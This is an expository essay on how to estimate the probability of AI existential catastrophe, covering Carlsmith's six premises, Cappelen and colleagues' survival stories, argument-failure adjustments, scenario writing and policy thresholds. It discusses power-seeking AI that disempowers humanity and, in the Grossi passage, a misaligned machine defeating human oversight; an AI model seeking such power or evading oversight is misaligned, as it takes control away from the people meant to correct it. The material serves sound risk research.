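| P5 | If half the world's farmland became unusable for ten years, what share of people would survive? | Agricultural scientists and historians of famine | Whether the survivors could ever regain control |

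The question for P3 is probably the easiest to answer well. Forecasters can start from the rate of about 18% in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, lower it for the penalty, and adjust it for newer models. The result will be known within a few years, and the organisers can then score the forecasters.

A question can also be so precise that its answer says little about the risk. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration thought instrumental convergence was important to the risk, but the question about four peer-reviewed studies had no value of information for the median person in either group. One participant said such a demonstration wouldn't be very difficult, and another said everything depended on who judged it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues more generally that the clear-cut questions of forecasting tournaments leave out the messiness of real situations.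 Asking several questions about each premise helps, because a forecaster who is right about all of them has probably understood something that no single question captures.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people can read conditional questions, such as the one for P2, in two ways. Suppose forecasters are asked how likely a catastrophe is if the United States passes strict AI laws. The laws might make a catastrophe less likely, but their passing might also be a sign that something alarming has happened, which would make it more likely. Similarly, someone asked about P4 on the assumption that P1 is true may imagine that only the machine is different, or that the whole world is careless enough to have built it. The organisers should tell participants which reading they mean. When the aim is to judge a chain of premises, they should choose the second, because the machine in P4 would have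 to exist in a world where P1 had come true.

Most of the disagreement is in the last column of the table, and asking more experts would not reduce it. A security specialist can estimate how long a company takes to notice an intruder because she has investigated many intrusions, but she has no cases to draw on when judging whether a machine could defeat every government at once. Her answer may still be useful, but the organisers should record it as a guess and keep it separate from her answers about intruders.

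## Arriving at a probability, or declining to give one

Once specialists have given a probability for each premise, the usual way to combine the figures is to multiply them. If A has a 60% chance of happening, and B has a 50% chance of happening when A does, there is a 30% chance of both.

The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in each of two neighbouring towns. Multiplying 30% by 30% gives 9% for rain in both, which is too low because the same clouds pass over both towns. If it rains in the second town on 90% of the days when it rains in the first, the right answer is 27%.

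### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He judged each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. | 65% | 65% |
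| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
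| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which factors had changed.

Modest changes to every factor change the product a lot. Adding ten points to each, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%, while subtracting ten points from each gives about 1.6%. Two people who never differ by more than 20 points on a premise can therefore differ eightfold on the conclusion. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

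Changing one factor usually matters less. AI has improved faster since 2021 than many forecasters expected, so someone might now raise the first factor from 65% to 95%. If the others stayed the same, the product would be about 7.5%.

Carlsmith's figure covers more than the paperclip scenario. He avoids relying on the idea of a maximiser, so a catastrophe caused by a system with a dozen goals could fit his premises but not P1. The paperclip scenario should therefore get a lower probability than his for the same date.

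### Whether more premises mean a lower number

Some people distrust long lists of premises because a critic could make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If a cautious forecaster never gives a premise more than 90%, the conclusion gets at most about 35% with ten premises and about 12% with twenty, even if every premise is nearly certain. Carlsmith discusses this worry and cites Yudkowsky, who calls the mistake the "Multiple Stage Fallacy".

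It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and that earlier warnings failed to prevent it. A reader who still pictures today's world will probably underestimate how likely this premise is.

The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and treats the product of his premises' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

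He replies that short lists can leave out necessary steps. Someone who gives a new restaurant a 60% chance of lasting five years may have forgotten that it still needs a lease, a licence and a cook. Some events do require many things to happen, and finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he reduced his argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. When he reworded the premises to describe ways of avoiding catastrophe, he got about a 95% chance of avoiding it.

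This is a weak check, as he admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to be consistent. A better check would be to give the long and short versions to different people. If their answers differed greatly, neither product would deserve much trust until somebody found the step that caused the difference.

### Starting from destruction

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They begin with an argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask what could prevent this. They consider four possibilities:

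- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the chance of destruction is found by multiplying their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed. If every safeguard has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 10% it is about 66%, and at 90% it is 0.01%.

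Cappelen and colleagues think that the challenges facing each survival story rule out the most optimistic of these figures, and that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the risk below 5%, they must also give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of saving us if extremely powerful AI arrives.

We can't directly compare this 5% with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years, while Carlsmith stops at 2070. They also count an outcome as destruction if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives.

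The starting point can affect the estimate even when the dates and definitions match. Suppose Maria gives a 10% chance to any claim about the future that sounds speculative. If she considers four steps that disaster requires, she gets a risk of 0.01%. If she considers four ways of avoiding disaster, she gets a risk of 66%. Each way of avoiding disaster denies one of the steps towards it, so her two sets of answers contradict each other. She has treated "speculative" as if it meant "unlikely", and the wording determined which claims sounded speculative.

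Cappelen and colleagues see an advantage in making optimists explain how humanity will survive. This is useful if optimists have never done so, but it doesn't make survival any less likely. A reader can do the calculation both ways and then revise any answers that conflict.

### What the commentators objected to

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several replies. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the list leaves out some ways of surviving, so the method may exaggerate the risk. In one omitted scenario, many superhuman AI systems exist and the well-behaved ones restrain the others. If this had a 20% chance of saving humanity after everything else had failed, a risk of 6.25% would fall to 5%. Dung suggests using this method for an upper bound and methods like Carlsmith's for a lower one.

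In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. The comparison is not very reassuring, because we know why people miss parties from seeing it happen many times, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

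Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, thinks Cappelen and colleagues haven't shown that alignment faces a serious challenge. Countries have conflicting goals, he says, but that alone doesn't show that one of them will destroy humanity. We would also need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders willing to use them. They reply that countries deter one another because each can harm the other, whereas people may be unable to deter much more powerful machines. This reply is reasonable for the most powerful systems, but it doesn't explain why those systems would want to destroy us. If alignment had an 80% chance of working instead of 50%, the 6.25% estimate would fall to 2.5%.

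Other objections point towards a higher number. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the probability of destruction is higher than it first appears, because of how the safeguards are related. Dependence between safeguards can raise it. Suppose that when alignment fails, the machine is usually clever enough to defeat oversight too, so oversight has only a 10% chance of working. If the other three safeguards each have a 50% chance, the risk is about 11%. The conditional probabilities should allow for this dependence, but someone who assigns 50% to all four safeguards probably hasn't considered it.

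Vredenburgh objects that some dangers build up gradually. A financial crisis can happen without an all-powerful bank if a network of banks slowly becomes fragile and then suffers a shock. Similarly, many modest AI systems could weaken the institutions people depend on, even if AI never became extremely powerful. Cappelen and colleagues answer that a situation in which weak systems could destroy humanity over hundreds of years would not count as a technical plateau. This answer preserves the formula but makes a technical plateau harder to achieve, so anyone who gave the plateau a high probability because they imagined AI progress stalling should now lower that probability.

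### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for argument failure, the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

We average the probability the argument gives with the probability we would assign if the argument were flawed, weighting each by how likely it is to apply.

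Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed we put the risk at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these two numbers shows that the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. Our estimate of the total risk is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

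*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. A physicist asked about the danger of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify using such a number directly, though a second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the chance that both are wrong.

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 90%. They think the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 5% without it. Their overall estimate should be half of 90% plus half of 5%, or 47.5%.

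The 5% in this example is as important as the 90%, and harder to defend. If the person would put the risk at 0.1% without the argument, the result is about 45%. If they would put it at 30%, the result is 60%. People who are almost certain of disaster also need to be almost certain of their reasoning. If their argument implies a 99% risk and they would otherwise put it at 5%, they would have to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound to reach 95% overall.

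Moderate estimates usually change less than extreme ones after allowing for flawed reasoning. If there is an 80% chance that the reasoning behind Carlsmith's 5% estimate is sound, and the risk is otherwise 10%, the overall estimate is 6%.

Ord and colleagues judge an argument's reliability by dividing it into a background theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In the paperclip argument, the theory might be that capable systems choose whatever has the highest expected value. The model would be the choice of P1 to P5, and the calculation would be multiplying their probabilities. If the theory, model and calculation had a 95%, 60% and 98% chance of being good enough, the whole argument would have about a 56% chance of being good enough.

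The calculation should also be checked. Ord and colleagues report studies suggesting that hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. The preprint of *AI Survival Stories* contains two slips. It gives the risk as roughly 24% to 81% if each survival story has a chance between 5% and 25%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ is about 0.32. It also claims that the most optimistic forecaster gives survival a chance 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction, and their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.

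These slips hardly affect the paper's argument, but they would have misled a reader who relied on either figure. Errors in the model are more worrying, because repeating the multiplication can't reveal a missing premise or survival story.

### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look for the missing possibilities. It argues that nobody can give a probability to an event that nobody has thought of, and that people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have already happened. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and costly each one was. Decision-makers would summarise the results, and the process would begin again.

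They model this on American terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. In 2024 it described a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, gave the wind speed, and asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of writing moves some events out of the last group. They start from a standard insurance formula:

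X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t, each Z is the loss from one disaster, and X(t) is the total loss up to time t. If a certain kind of disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion each time, the expected loss is $200 million a year. A risk analyst who has never thought of that kind of disaster leaves the whole $200 million out of the estimate.

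In their analysis, the process works better if the writers and underwriters are independent, if they study several kinds of risk in parallel, and if the stories include causes and possible countermeasures. It gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, under assumptions about cost that they consider reasonable. They also expect it to limit pessimism, because underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability.

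They acknowledge that the method can't remove the deepest uncertainty, as the insurance example shows. In the Atlanta exercise, the government specified the attack and asked insurers only to estimate the losses. Insurers have records of what they insure in Atlanta, but an underwriter has no comparable records for estimating how likely P4 is. Detail can also mislead, because adding a street corner and a wind speed makes an attack easier to picture, even though an attack in that exact place is less likely than an attack somewhere in the city.

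For the paperclip argument, the method would probably be most useful with P4. The writers would have to say how the machine gets its steel and how the police respond. Computer security specialists could then judge the early steps, but they would know much less about the later ones.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates like Carlsmith's. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they think companies may find it helpful. But a government that restricts what people do has to justify itself to those who disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor find no adequate justification for any of these estimates.

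Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction or anything much like one. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a similar theory of technological progress or of losing control of AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the probabilities given by a pessimistic AI expert and an optimistic superforecaster could differ by a factor of at least 100.

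A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other does too, but never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the usual logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better, and with another common rule about a trillion.

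This is a strong argument against trusting someone's extinction estimate because she forecasts elections well. It is weaker against large disagreements about common events, because a forecaster who said 50% whenever the true probability was 1% would be easy to catch.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who chooses to study AI risk. They mention that there are reasons people may underestimate the risk, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

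Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unprecedented events can be useful in policy. According to a summary of the reply, forecasts make it possible to track who is right about AI progress and complement other methods such as scenario planning. This is true of AI progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor already support forecasting it. The disagreement is over extinction, where a record of good short-term forecasts has so far not shown whose estimate to trust.

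*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) predates their essay but contains a better answer to it. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of danger without large statistical trials to support them. NASA still had to launch or wait. When a decision is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and people have to use rough, contested probabilities because they have no others.

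A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that, if the risk is so uncertain, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They promised to argue for this claim in a later essay, but the unreliability of other people's estimates doesn't establish it.

Another reader pointed out that the usual estimates mix up the danger with people's response to it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for the Earth and everyone expected a space agency to deflect it, the chance of disaster might be low, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a mistake. A government choosing an AI policy needs to compare the risk if it adopts the policy with the risk if it doesn't. A single figure already includes somebody's guess about which policy the government will choose.

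Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that an unexplained estimate of 10% should carry no authority. But governments still have to judge how large the risk is, since a decision not to act also depends on that judgement.

### Ranges and thresholds

A range is more honest than a single figure when small changes to the premises have such large effects. The shape of the range can matter too. Suppose a risk is the product of two independent factors, and each is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The average risk is 25%, but there is a 75% chance that the true risk is below 1% and a 25% chance that it is about 98%. A decision that has to be made today depends on the average. If the decision can wait, the spread shows how valuable it would be to find out which case we are in.

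Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, uses ranges for the separate factors and puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. Carlsmith also tried ranges, but warns that sampling from them can miss correlations between premises.

A range is easiest to use with a threshold, the probability at which a decision would change. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a programme of safety tests costs 1 unit and halves the risk. The tests are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, so people who accept Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% can support them without agreeing on a number. Suppose a ban costs 100 units and eliminates the risk. Compared with doing nothing, the ban is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%, so the range doesn't settle whether to impose it.

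People who can't agree even on a range can look for a choice that does acceptably under each of their views. With the same invented costs, the expected losses are:

| Choice | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Safety tests | 1.5 | 26 | 101 |
| Ban | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The tests are never more than 1 unit worse than the best choice, while doing nothing can be 100 units worse and a ban 99. But this result depends on whose views are in the table. At a risk of 40%, for example, the tests would lose 201 units and the ban 100. The result also depends on the tests halving the risk, which is as hard to establish as some of the premises.

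Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible. This is stricter than the rule most people follow when they insure a house, since fire insurance wastes money if there is no fire. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, the safety tests would need some other benefit, such as finding ordinary faults.

Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers avoid choices with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. This seems to remove the need to estimate a probability, but Vredenburgh points out that the result depends on how we group the choices. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk, and each new AI system adds 0.1%. Every release is acceptable by itself, but 50 of them together carry a risk of nearly 5%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that anyone applying the principle properly would count how this year's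 release makes later ones more likely, and would stop at some point. They accept that in practice it is hard to tell when to stop.

Someone can also decline to give a probability for one premise and still put a limit on the probability of the whole scenario. Suppose they give P1 10%, P2 50%, P3 60% and P5 90%, each on the assumption that the premises before it are true, but can't estimate P4. Even if P4 were certain, the chance of the paperclip scenario would be at most 2.7%. If there is a 10% chance that this reasoning is flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the limit rises to about 2.9%. With the invented costs above, a risk at that limit would justify the safety tests but not the ban. If P4 had only a 1% chance of being true, the total risk would be about 0.5%, mostly from the chance that the reasoning is flawed, and the tests would still be worthwhile.
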